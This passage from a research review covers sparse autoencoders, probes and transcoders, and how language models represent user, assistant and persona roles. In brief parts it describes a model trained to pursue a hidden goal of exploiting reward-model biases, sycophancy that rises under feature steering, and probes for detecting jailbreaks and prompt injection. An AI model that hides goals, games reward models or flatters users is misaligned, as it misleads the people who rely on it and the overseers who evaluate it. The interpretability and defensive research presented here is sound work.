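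The ordinary SAEs did only slightly better than the baselines, if at all. On a test of how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a written description, the SAEs scored 0.90 and the baselines 0.87. In sparse probing, which predicts a concept from one or a few features, the SAEs scored 0.72 and the baselines 0.69. On a test of editing single facts, such as the country a city is in, the SAEs scored 0.72 and the baselines 0.73.

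The most successful baseline was only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but that still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to the starting point. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning the directions does help. Sparse probing did not show this difference, since both kinds of SAE scored 0.70 at one sparsity setting. The researchers explain that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Someone who picks the best feature for a role out of 65,000 should therefore compare it with the best feature from a partly random dictionary.

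Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used real activations but chose text in which the concepts were known. Every sentence has the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The roles are grammatical rather than conversational, and each concept combines a role with a word, such as "actor as subject". Zhang and McCoy trained ordinary SAEs and supervised SAEs, which have an extra objective that ties features to the known concepts. The table shows the probability that a concept's feature is more active when the concept is present than when it is absent, so 50% is chance.

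| Model | Ordinary SAE | Supervised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.52% | 99.99% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.84% | 99.40% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.63% | 97.26% |
| OLMo2-13B | 93.97% | 99.85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.11% | 99.78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.94% | 99.45% |

The first three models produce representations of whole texts for uses such as search, and the last three generate text. All the ordinary SAEs explained at least 97% of the variance, including the one for ModernBERT, whose features matched the concepts worst. The features for the text-generating models matched them much better, but the test was easy because every concept was far more common than many personas are in ordinary training text. Each occupation was the subject of about one sentence in 77.

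The study also suggests another way a dictionary could miss a role. Zhang and McCoy model an activation as a sum of products, each combining a content vector with the vector for its role. A dictionary could then have features for "actor as subject" and "chef as subject" but none for "subject". If a model represents conversations this way, the dictionary might have separate features for the user's anger, the user's confusion and the assistant's confusion. A search for a single "user" feature would then fail, although many features would include the user's role.

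### Comparing SAE features with ordinary probes

If a dictionary breaks activations down into the model's own concepts, its features should be a good starting point for a classifier, especially when the training data is poor. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether a tweet was happy. For each task, they trained a linear probe on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

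To compare the methods fairly, the researchers simulated how someone would choose one in practice. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

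They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They reduced the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
- They changed the test data, for instance by translating it into another language.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in the first two settings. In the other two, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with ordinary logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average. One SAE probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for scientific equipment. Keeping only its most relevant feature, "mentions of living rooms", raised its AUROC on the changed data by 0.024.

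None of these tasks concerned conversational roles, but Smith and colleagues studied a related task, detecting whether a user intends harm. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with types of jailbreak absent from the training set. A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B was almost perfect even on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes that used five or more features were nearly perfect on prompts like those in the training set but did not transfer as well to new ones, although the researchers had expected sparse probes to transfer better.

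The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe, because the researchers had used SAE features to find and remove misleading formatting differences that the probe might otherwise have learned. They also suspected that their dictionaries lacked features specific to chats, since the training text had not included the model's own replies. Training the dictionaries further on these replies improved the results but did not close the gap with the linear probe.

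### The dispute over what SAEs are for

Smith and colleagues concluded that current SAEs do not find the concepts needed for an important practical task. Because of their own results and several other disappointing ones, their team gave SAE research a lower priority. They still considered SAEs useful for investigating puzzling behaviour and generating hypotheses.

Samuel Marks, who had used SAE features to make a classifier ignore gender, replied that sparse probing does not test the main claims made for SAEs, which are that features represent concepts clearly and that together they describe the activations completely. Marks argued that the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they use a few features instead of the whole activation, which might not be true even if both claims were. Marks thinks a fairer test would have people read the feature descriptions and choose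 which features a classifier may use.

One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. The researcher allowed that "harmful intent" might not be a single concept for the model. Another reader made the same point, saying the model may represent "schmarmful intent", an invented concept that almost matches the researchers' own. The reader suggested testing whether features predict the model's behavior, such as refusing a request, rather than a human label. This distinction also matters for role concepts, since a feature may track what the model treats as user text even when the tags label it differently.

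*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) reconciles the positive and negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by distinguishing known from unknown concepts. The negative results come from detecting, steering or removing known concepts, where an ordinary probe has an advantage because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. The positive results come from discovering unknown concepts, such as the properties of a headline that attract readers. The preprint's full title ends "Not to Act on Known Concepts", but in the abstract Peng and colleagues write only that SAEs "may be less effective" at this. The 2026 conference version keeps that wording but drops the phrase from the title.

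A result from May 2026 supports the more cautious wording. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, SAEs had performed much worse than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the features were poorly labeled. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best matches in each forum, and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features worked about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Despite the claim in the paper's title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, steering still did not fully match asking the model to include the topic.

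Their method selects topics for which the dictionary already has a good feature, and it uses only tags that occur at least 50 times. It shows that some features are much better for steering than the earlier results suggested, but a researcher who starts with a particular role can't assume that the dictionary has such a feature for it.

Peng and colleagues also argue that SAEs suit discovery because researchers can catch an unreliable feature by testing the hypothesis it suggested. A feature that responds to only half of a persona's replies can still lead someone to notice the persona. But this argument applies only to mistaken and incomplete features, because when a role has no feature, the dictionary gives researchers no hypothesis to test.

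Researchers can make omissions less likely by training the dictionary on text in which unusual roles are more common. In the earlier example, raising the rare role's share of tokens from 0.1% to 2% would increase its gain from 0.0039 to 0.078, almost twice that of the common role. But they have to guess which kinds of conversation contain the missing roles.

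## Tracing a role signal to its causes with transcoders

Probes and SAEs describe a model's activations at one point in the network. If a probe gives a passage a high Userness score, neither method shows whether the passage's tag, wording or position produced it. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about a feature on a scale from showing that it is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation, and they place a successful probe near the lower end. Transcoders can support stronger claims because researchers can use them to trace a signal back through the layers to the tokens it came from.

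### Features that describe a computation

An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP and predicts its output:

MLP(x) ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i + b

Here f_i is the activation of feature i on the input x, d_i is the feature's decoder direction, and b is a constant vector. Each feature therefore describes a step in a computation. For example, a feature might detect first-person wording and add a vector that later layers use as a signal of the user role. SAE features could show that the wording and the signal are both present, but not that one led to the other.

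An MLP is hard to trace through because the effect of one part of its input depends on the rest. With a transcoder in its place, each active feature adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so researchers can calculate the contributions separately and add them up.

Ordinary transcoders often learn the same concept at several layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to reduce this repetition. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but if the model does strengthen the concept step by step, it can hide those steps.

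### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows what contributed to one number on one prompt. The number is usually the model's score for a particular next token. The graph's nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the output and the transcoder's errors. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A = a_s · w

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is the amount that one unit of it adds to the target.

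Suppose a probe's score for user text is 10, and this score is the target. A feature for question words has an activation of 3 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 6. A feature for the user tag has an activation of 1 and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 1.5. The token embeddings contribute 0.5 and the errors contribute 2. The question-word feature accounts for 60% of the score, and the researcher can repeat the calculation with that feature as the target to see what activated it.

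Real graphs are much larger. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers keep only the most influential nodes and edges. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), the graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" still had 1,182 features after this pruning. The paper cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph.

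### What the graphs leave unexplained

Contributions add up this way only because researchers freeze the attention patterns, which means they record how much each token attends to the others and treat these amounts as fixed. The graph then shows which information moved between tokens, but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the answer to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how the model identified that option as correct.

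This gap is serious for message roles because a tag affects the words inside it only through attention. A graph for a longer conversation might show that a tool tag contributed to a probe's score on a token, but not why that token attended to the tool tag instead of an earlier user tag.

Error nodes are a second gap in the trace. Each one stands for the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce, and it has no incoming edges, so the trace stops there. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace through features all the way back to the input tokens. The best of four designs in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.617, so about 38% of the influence started at error nodes. The same design scored 0.902 on completeness, a more lenient measure that gives credit for each node whose direct inputs are mostly features. *CLT-Forge* (Draye,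 Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for transcoders on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

Transcoders can leave much more of the model's computation unexplained on unusual text than they do on average. In one test by Ameisen and colleagues, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The same problem could affect prompt injections that use strange formatting to imitate another role.

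The graphs also omit inactive features, so they do not show a role concept that mattered because it was suppressed. And a transcoder may reproduce an MLP's output through a different computation from the model's own. Researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the estimated influence of one feature on another and the effect of ablating the first.

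### Tracing back from a probe

A model can represent a concept that doesn't appear in the next word it produces. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) therefore traced graphs back from a probe's score, S = θ·x, where θ is the probe's direction and x is the activation. They call this method Concept-Targeted Attribution.

They applied it to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with probes for four concepts, none of which is a role:

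- Toxicity: toxic sentences and inoffensive rewrites of them.
- Sentiment: positive and negative film reviews.
- Reasoning: questions that require several linked facts and questions that require only one.
- Truthfulness: true and false statements.

The researchers calculated each probe as a difference of means at the last token, using a balanced set of 10,000 examples, and held out a fifth of them for testing. They traced each concept from the layer where its average score rose most steeply, because a later layer might give higher accuracy merely by carrying forward a concept the model has already formed.

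For 50 prompts per concept, the researchers built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token. They then ablated the features that appeared only in the first graph, only in the second, or in both. The table gives the average probe score in Gemma and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose next token changed.

| Concept | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without output-only features | Without shared features |
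|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the score by more than half and changed no next tokens, while removing the output-only features changed every next token but barely affected the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separate mechanisms to represent these concepts and to produce its output.

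Part of this separation follows from how the features were chosen. A feature counts as probe-only if it has a large estimated effect on the score but too small an effect on the next token to stay in the other graph. The ablations confirm that these estimates were roughly right, but they do not show that most of the toxicity signal is separate from the output. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score by 66 points, while removing the probe-only features lowered it by 61. For truthfulness, the shared features had about three times the effect of the probe-only ones.

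The results for Llama were weaker. Removing the probe-only features lowered the toxicity score from 0.43 to −0.10 and never changed the next token. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, and removing its 11 or so probe-only features had no measurable effect. The sentiment score went from −0.47 to 2.40, about five times as far from zero, although Palit and colleagues describe this as a move towards zero.

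### A well-formed graph can still come from wording

Palit and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a graph predicts the probe's accuracy. For each concept and layer in Gemma, they calculated 35 properties of the graphs, such as how densely the nodes were connected, and averaged them over 100 prompts. A regression model predicted accuracy for concept-layer combinations it had not been trained on. The predicted and actual accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that predicted the average accuracy at each layer. Accurate probes tended to have graphs with a few dominant nodes.

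This pattern was weaker for truthfulness, where only graph density differed significantly between layers with high and low accuracy. In Llama, the overall correlation was 0.81, but it fell to 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero, after the researchers subtracted each concept's average accuracy. The test in Gemma was also fairly easy, because the graphs at neighbouring layers shared most of their features and the regression could train on a layer's neighbours.

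Even if we could predict a probe's accuracy perfectly, we would not know what the probe detects. The graphs for toxicity were among the clearest, and Palit and colleagues had paired sentences on the same topic so that the probe would detect harmful intent instead of keywords. Yet two features in the first layer accounted for most of the signal. One responds to insults about people's mental capacity, and the other to expletives and slurs.

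The reasoning probe had a similar problem. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 prompts that required reasoning and in none that required only a single fact. But it responds to phrases such as "formal or casual", so it detects a way of wording a question. One of the most informative features for truthfulness responds to place names, which were common in the true and false statements.

These findings are useful because they reveal flaws that accuracy alone would miss, but they depend on naming the features correctly. Palit and colleagues give one feature two different descriptions, at least one of which must be incomplete. They first describe it as detecting expletives and slurs. The same feature was also the most informative one for sentiment, where they describe it as detecting the style of film reviews and where it was about equally active on positive and negative reviews.

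### Role features in published graphs

Few published attribution graphs contain features for the Assistant, the user or a persona. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed examples in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features.

In one example, researchers asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. In a conversation between a human and an assistant, the model responded with an apology that it could find no record of him. When it only had to complete a sentence about Batkin, it made up an answer, pickleball. The graph for the apology shows that features active on most human–assistant conversations directly activate a group of "can't answer" features. For a famous name such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress this group. In the Assistant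 role, the model therefore declines to answer by default, unless the subject is familiar.

When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin. This result is better evidence for the later part of the circuit than for its link to the Assistant role. The researchers also had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activations, and they think they found only part of the mechanism.

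A second example is a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One such bias was a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 of their short human–assistant prompts, but in only one when they removed the chat format. Their graphs show that this feature and a group of related ones receive input from features for human–assistant conversations and AI. Inhibiting the whole group of bias features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

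This is the best transcoder evidence that training can attach a trait to the Assistant. The transcoder was not trained on chats, so it did not learn the connection from its own training data. But the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, which made the feature easier to recognise. The comparison also removed the whole chat format, so the feature might respond to any conversation rather than specifically to the Assistant. Keeping the format but telling the model to play another character would help separate these explanations.

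*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to model what reasoning training changed in a model's MLPs, and traces in one graph why the model wrote "Wait" before reconsidering an answer. Some of the input came from features that are active only on formatting tokens in the system or user prompt, so the chat format helped trigger a behavior of the reasoning model. But one graph can't show whether these features represent a role or just the presence of a template.

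These examples are all selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How to trace a role probe

Tracing a role probe requires transcoders for a chat model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a set for Gemma-3-4B-IT, the model in which Danilov and colleagues searched for personas, but did so to study how the model combines images and text.

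The next choice is the number to trace. Since a softmax probe's probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores, a researcher who wants to know why it prefers "user" to "tool" could trace the difference between those two scores:

log(p_user / p_tool) = (w_user − w_tool)·x + (b_user − b_tool)

The vector w_user − w_tool then replaces θ. The researcher would write short passages in the style of a user and of a tool, put each passage inside each kind of tag in turn, and compare the four resulting graphs.

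If the score comes almost entirely from features for questions and first-person wording, whichever tag surrounds the text, the probe would be detecting style, and it would be misleading to call its output the message's role. If Ye and colleagues are right that the model itself combines tag and style into one signal, features for both should feed a common feature before they reach the probe. If they reach the probe by separate routes instead, the probe may be adding up two things that the model keeps apart. That would be evidence against the single-signal interpretation, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because the transcoder might have failed to learn the common feature or the two cues might combine in attention.

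The researcher would then ablate the features to check the graph. Ablating them one at a time could be misleading, because *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that ablating a single feature of a cross-layer transcoder usually had no effect. Ablating features in groups would be especially important for persona probes, because in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the closest match between any feature and a persona vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.380. That feature's direction therefore accounts for about 14% of the vector's squared length.

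As with steering, the test needs a comparison with random groups that have the same number of features in each layer. Birardi and Paulo used this control when they replaced the features for one US state with those for another. The model's answer changed to the new state's capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random groups.

The last step is to test whether the model uses the signal. The researcher could place an instruction inside a tool result and build a second graph for the model's choice between following and ignoring it. Palit and colleagues took an unchanged next token as evidence that a concept was separate from the output, but the same result would count against a role probe meant to warn of prompt injection. If removing the features behind a high Userness made the model no less likely to follow the instruction, the probe might still recognise text that sounds like a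 user, but it would be a poor guide to whether the model was treating the text as a user's.

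## Testing probes and features against each other

A probe depends on a researcher's labels, and a feature depends on what the SAE happened to learn, so comparing them can expose some of the errors in each. Researchers can start with a probe and look for the features behind its score. They can also start with an unexpected feature, write down what it seems to represent, label new text accordingly, and check whether a probe finds the same concept.

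### From a probe to features

The first step is to compare the probe's direction with the features' directions. An SAE rebuilds an activation x as a sum of decoder directions d_i, each multiplied by the feature's activation z_i, so the probe's score is approximately

w·x ≈ Σ_i z_i (w·d_i) + constant

A feature's contribution therefore depends on both how active it is and how well its direction matches the probe's. Suppose feature A has a match of 0.9 and an average activation of 0.1, while feature B has a match of 0.3 and an average activation of 10. A contributes 0.09 and B contributes 3, even though a ranking by direction alone would put A first.

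This mistake affected the truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*. Ablating the 16 features whose directions best matched the probe changed 6.1% of the model's answers, while ablating 16 chosen by a method that also used their activations changed 17.6%. Only three features were in both groups.

If a probe's direction is a difference of means, putting it through the SAE's encoder as if it were an activation does not reliably show which features it contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Their direction for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) produced activations of 95.0 and 36.3 in its top two features. A vector of zeros produced 89.1 and 35.9 in the same features, so these activations came almost entirely from the encoder's offsets. Subtracting the means had removed components that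 all normal activations share and that the offsets are there to cancel. Making the direction longer does not restore them.

The encoder also cannot output negative values, so when a feature is more active on the negative side of a contrast, the encoder cannot represent the decrease. Of the features active on either side of the corrigibility contrast, 51.2% were more active on the negative side. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations on each side before subtracting, which is how Sun and colleagues select features.

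An accurate probe may also have uncertain weights. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports logistic-regression probes trained with four strengths of penalty on large weights. All were at least 98% accurate on their training data, but the probe with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of its 30 most heavily weighted features with the unpenalised one. The best penalty settings for role probes on Qwen and Gemma differed by a factor of 100,000, so a list of the features behind a role probe could depend heavily on the setting. A researcher can repeat the comparison for several settings, or use a difference of means, which has no penalty.

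The second step is to train a new probe on the activations of a few features and see how much of the original probe's accuracy it recovers. Researchers usually choose the features whose average activation differs most between the two classes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) warns that this can favour features with large activations over ones that separate the classes well. Suppose one feature averages 50 on user text and 45 on tool text, with a standard deviation of 20. Another averages 1 on user text and 0 on tool text, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first feature has the larger difference, 5 against 1, but the second separates the classes much better because its averages are 5 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.25 for the first.

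Finally, the researcher examines what the features leave unexplained. If x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, the probe's score has two parts:

w·x = w·x̂ + w·(x − x̂)

The second part comes from information that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If this part alone separates the roles well, the dictionary has missed something that the probe can detect. If the first part separates them but the small probe does not, the information is probably spread over many features. If a word classifier does so well that the original probe can barely improve on it, there may be nothing except wording for the features to explain.

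These steps describe how the probe works, but finding out whether the model uses the same features still requires ablation and steering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends testing three properties: necessity (whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses), sufficiency (whether activating it alone produces the behaviour) and specificity (whether it is free of other concepts). Palit and colleagues' method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, can also trace the probe's score back through earlier layers.

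### From a feature to a probe

Suppose a search turns up a feature whose strongest examples are replies such as "We will refund you within five days." The researcher might suspect that it represents the model speaking on behalf of an organisation. They then need to write a hypothesis about when the feature should and should not be active. For example, it should be active when a clinic's receptionist says "Your appointment is on Tuesday", which does not contain "we", and inactive on "we obtain" in a mathematical proof.

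*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests both kinds of prediction on features selected for being more active on reasoning than on other text. The researchers first inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this strongly activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For the remaining features, a language model wrote passages that activated the feature without containing any reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning passages so that they no longer activated it. No feature passed all the tests. Role features selected by a similar contrast need the same checks.

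The next step is for labellers to label new conversations without seeing the feature's activations. If they know that the feature was active, they may interpret an ambiguous reply in its favour, and the probe would then learn to reproduce the feature instead of testing it. The sample must also include conversations in which the feature was inactive, to show what the feature misses. Comparing two people's labels for the same conversations shows whether the hypothesis is clear enough to apply.

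The researcher then trains a probe on the full activations and tests it on new wording, such as replies without "we" and replies in another language. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for "living room" that detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it was inactive on the French phrase. Someone who tested it only in English would have thought it represented the room.

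The researcher cannot reuse the probe's weights on another model, because its activation space is different, but they can train a new probe on the same labelled text. If the new probe also works on new wording, the concept is probably not peculiar to the first model, though the second model may not have a single feature for it.

This procedure uses the dictionary for discovery and the probe for detection, the tasks that suit them according to Peng and colleagues. If the probe fails, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the labels may group replies that the model represents differently.

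### An example with 1,000 conversations

Suppose the researcher applies both methods to 1,000 conversations to find replies in which the model speaks for an organisation. The probe flags 200 conversations, the feature is active in 150, and 120 are in both groups.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags it | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Probe does not flag it | 30 | 770 | 800 |
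| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

If the two methods were unrelated, they would both flag about 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 30 conversations. The real overlap is four times as large. The methods also agree on 890 of the 1,000 conversations, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because most conversations are negative for both. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

expected agreement = 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.71

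kappa = (0.89 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it could not exceed 0.83, because the probe flags 200 conversations and the feature only 150, so the probe must flag at least 50 that the feature does not. The researcher should check whether some of the disagreement disappears when both methods flag the same number.

The 80 conversations that only the probe flags may show that the feature covers only part of the concept. They might all be in French, or all come from one kind of organisation for which the dictionary has a separate feature. The researcher can look for other features that are unusually active in these conversations, but may not find one. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a physics model predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction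 with an AUROC of 0.925, but no individual feature passed the study's tests for that task. The 80 conversations may also be false alarms caused by a cue in the probe's training data, such as a polite tone.

The 30 conversations that only the feature flags may contain a form of the role that the labellers overlooked, such as a spokesperson who never says "we". The feature might also represent something broader, such as any formal announcement, or the probe may have learned from incorrect labels. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature for ungrammatical text was active on sentences labelled grammatical in a well-known dataset, many of which were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, the feature matched the vote better than probes trained on the original labels did. Ordinary logistic regression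 also exposed many of the same errors, so finding them did not require an SAE.

To distinguish these explanations, someone should label all 110 disputed conversations, mixed with samples from the other two groups, without knowing which methods, if any, flagged each one. Only the sample from the 770 unflagged conversations can reveal roles that both methods miss. If a random 100 of them contain no example, the share of missed conversations among the 770 is probably below 3%, but that could still mean up to about 23 conversations.

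| Pattern | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | The role is present, or both respond to the same cue | Remove the cue but keep the role |
| Only the probe flags it | The feature is too narrow, its threshold is too high, or the probe responds to a confound | Look for other active features and relabel the conversation blind |
| Only the feature is active | The labels missed a variety of the role, the feature is too broad, or the probe's training labels were wrong | Relabel the conversation blind and rewrite the hypothesis |
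| Neither flags it | The role is absent, or both methods miss it | Read a random sample |
| Overlap is close to chance | The methods detect different things under one name | Steer with each direction and compare the effects |

### Addressivity: features selected from a theory

To study addressivity, Sun and colleagues used labelled contrast sets to select features that SAEs had learned without labels. They based three kinds of contrast on Bakhtin's theory that an utterance can imply an addressee through its form (as a letter does), its situation, or words such as pronouns.

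| Category | Positive set | Negative set |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The model's own chat format | Five other formats, including one with the labels "Human" and "Assistant" |
| Context | Instructions to respond to a user | Instructions to continue a text |
| Pronoun | "I think the answer is B" | "My friend thinks the answer is B" |

They tested Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each in a base version that was only pretrained and an instruct version that was trained further to follow instructions in conversation. From each contrast, they kept the feature that increased most and the one that decreased most.

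Only the context contrast clearly changes whether the output has an addressee. The pronoun contrast changes only whose opinion it is, and the user is the addressee both times. In the template contrast, several of the negative formats also imply a conversation, so the main difference may be whether the format is familiar. In the context contrast, the responses differ too, because the researchers kept examples only if the model replied in one condition and continued the text in the other. A selected feature could therefore detect the style of a conversational reply instead of the presence of an addressee.

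The researchers repeated the selection for the context and pronoun categories with new cues and texts to check whether the features depended on particular expressions. The same features came first in all 16 cases (four models, two categories, and two features per category). There were thousands of features to choose from, so this could not plausibly be a coincidence. But the new context set still contrasted replies with continuations, so a feature for conversational style would probably have come first again.

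One test measures whether models can identify whom the next speaker is addressing. It is more independent because it uses technical-support chats among four people. Removing the selected directions usually lowered accuracy in both base and instruct models. But for each feature, the researchers chose the layer with the largest drop on this same test, so the drop at that layer probably overstates the typical effect. They excluded a few cases in which the intervention made the output incoherent. A comparison with random directions would help show how much of the remaining effect came from general damage.

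They then steered the models and measured sycophancy on several benchmarks. Adding a positive feature should increase sycophancy, and adding a negative one should reduce it. The table shows how many comparisons were statistically significant in the predicted direction.

| Model | As predicted |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 58 of 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 54 of 60 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0 of 32 |
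| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 4 of 32 |

The context features had the largest effects. One benchmark uses forum posts whose authors ask whether they behaved badly. Without steering, Gemma's instruct model validated the authors 50 percentage points more often than people did. The positive context feature raised this gap to 81 points, and the negative one reduced it to 41.

The contrast between base and instruct models is harder to interpret because the researchers selected different features and steering strengths for each model. For example, they added Gemma's positive context feature at a strength of 70 in the instruct model and 7 in the base model. But differences in strength can't explain the whole contrast, because the positive pronoun feature had a clear effect in Gemma's instruct model at a strength of 5 and none in its base model at 7.

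For a more direct comparison, the researchers also steered the base and instruct versions of each model with the same feature from the base model. Gemma's instruct model became 7.8 percentage points more likely to side with a forum post's author, and its base model 0.5 points. For Llama, the increases were 36.8 and 19.8 points. This supports the claim that further training strengthened the link between addressivity and sycophancy, but it shows that Llama's base model already had such a link.

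As a control, the researchers steered the instruct models with random features at the same layers and strengths, using 100 examples per benchmark. In Gemma, random features at the strength used for the positive context feature left the validation gap at 47 points, close to its original value. But random features did change behavior in debates, in which a simulated user repeatedly disagrees with the model. At the strength used for Llama's positive template feature, they made the model first change its position at turn 2.22 on average, instead of turn 3.35. The shift that the template feature caused in debates is therefore weak evidence about addressivity.

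### When two categories select the same feature

In Llama's instruct model, the template and pronoun categories selected the same positive feature, number 20176. The model's scores for the two are therefore identical, so the total of 54 out of 60 counts ten results twice. Counting them once leaves between 44 and 47 successes out of 50. This barely changes the success rate, but Llama now provides five separate tests of the theory instead of six.

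The shared feature also shows how a researcher's categories can create an apparent distinction. If Sun and colleagues had trained one probe for template addressivity and another for pronoun addressivity, they would have obtained two directions with different names. This might have suggested that Llama represents two kinds of addressivity, even if both probes depended mainly on the same signal. The dictionary made the overlap obvious because each feature keeps the same identity across contrast sets.

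The model may still treat the two cues differently. The researchers selected only the strongest feature for each contrast, and the second or third might distinguish them. The dictionary may also have combined two concepts that the model keeps separate. In Gemma's instruct model, the strongest features for the two categories were different and came from different layers, so the overlap may be specific to Llama or its SAE. Comparing the top 50 features for each contrast would show whether the two categories share most of these features or just the strongest.

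Both contrasts might instead measure something outside Bakhtin's theory. Familiar chat formats and first-person opinions may both make the model answer more directly, and feature 20176 might respond to direct answers. One could test this by instructing the model to write direct answers addressed to no one, such as encyclopedia entries. If the feature were just as active, "addressivity" would be the wrong name for it, although it would still influence sycophancy.

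The experiment with the name "John" tested another assumption, that models learn to please the particular addressee named in their chat format. The researchers trained the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B in this way. Afterwards, the 9B model validated forum authors 49 percentage points more often than people did, both for John and for the five other names. Under pressure, it gave up a correct answer about 55% of the time for John and 54% for the others.

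The 2B model distinguished the names internally, since its later layers attended less to "John" than to names it had not seen in training, but this did not affect its sycophancy. On one measure, the training had little effect on the 9B model, which had abandoned correct answers 58% of the time before it. Another useful test would replace the names with a label such as "Document". If the model were equally sycophantic towards a document, its behaviour would depend on the slot the names filled and not on recognising an addressee.

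### Checking discovered features against an axis

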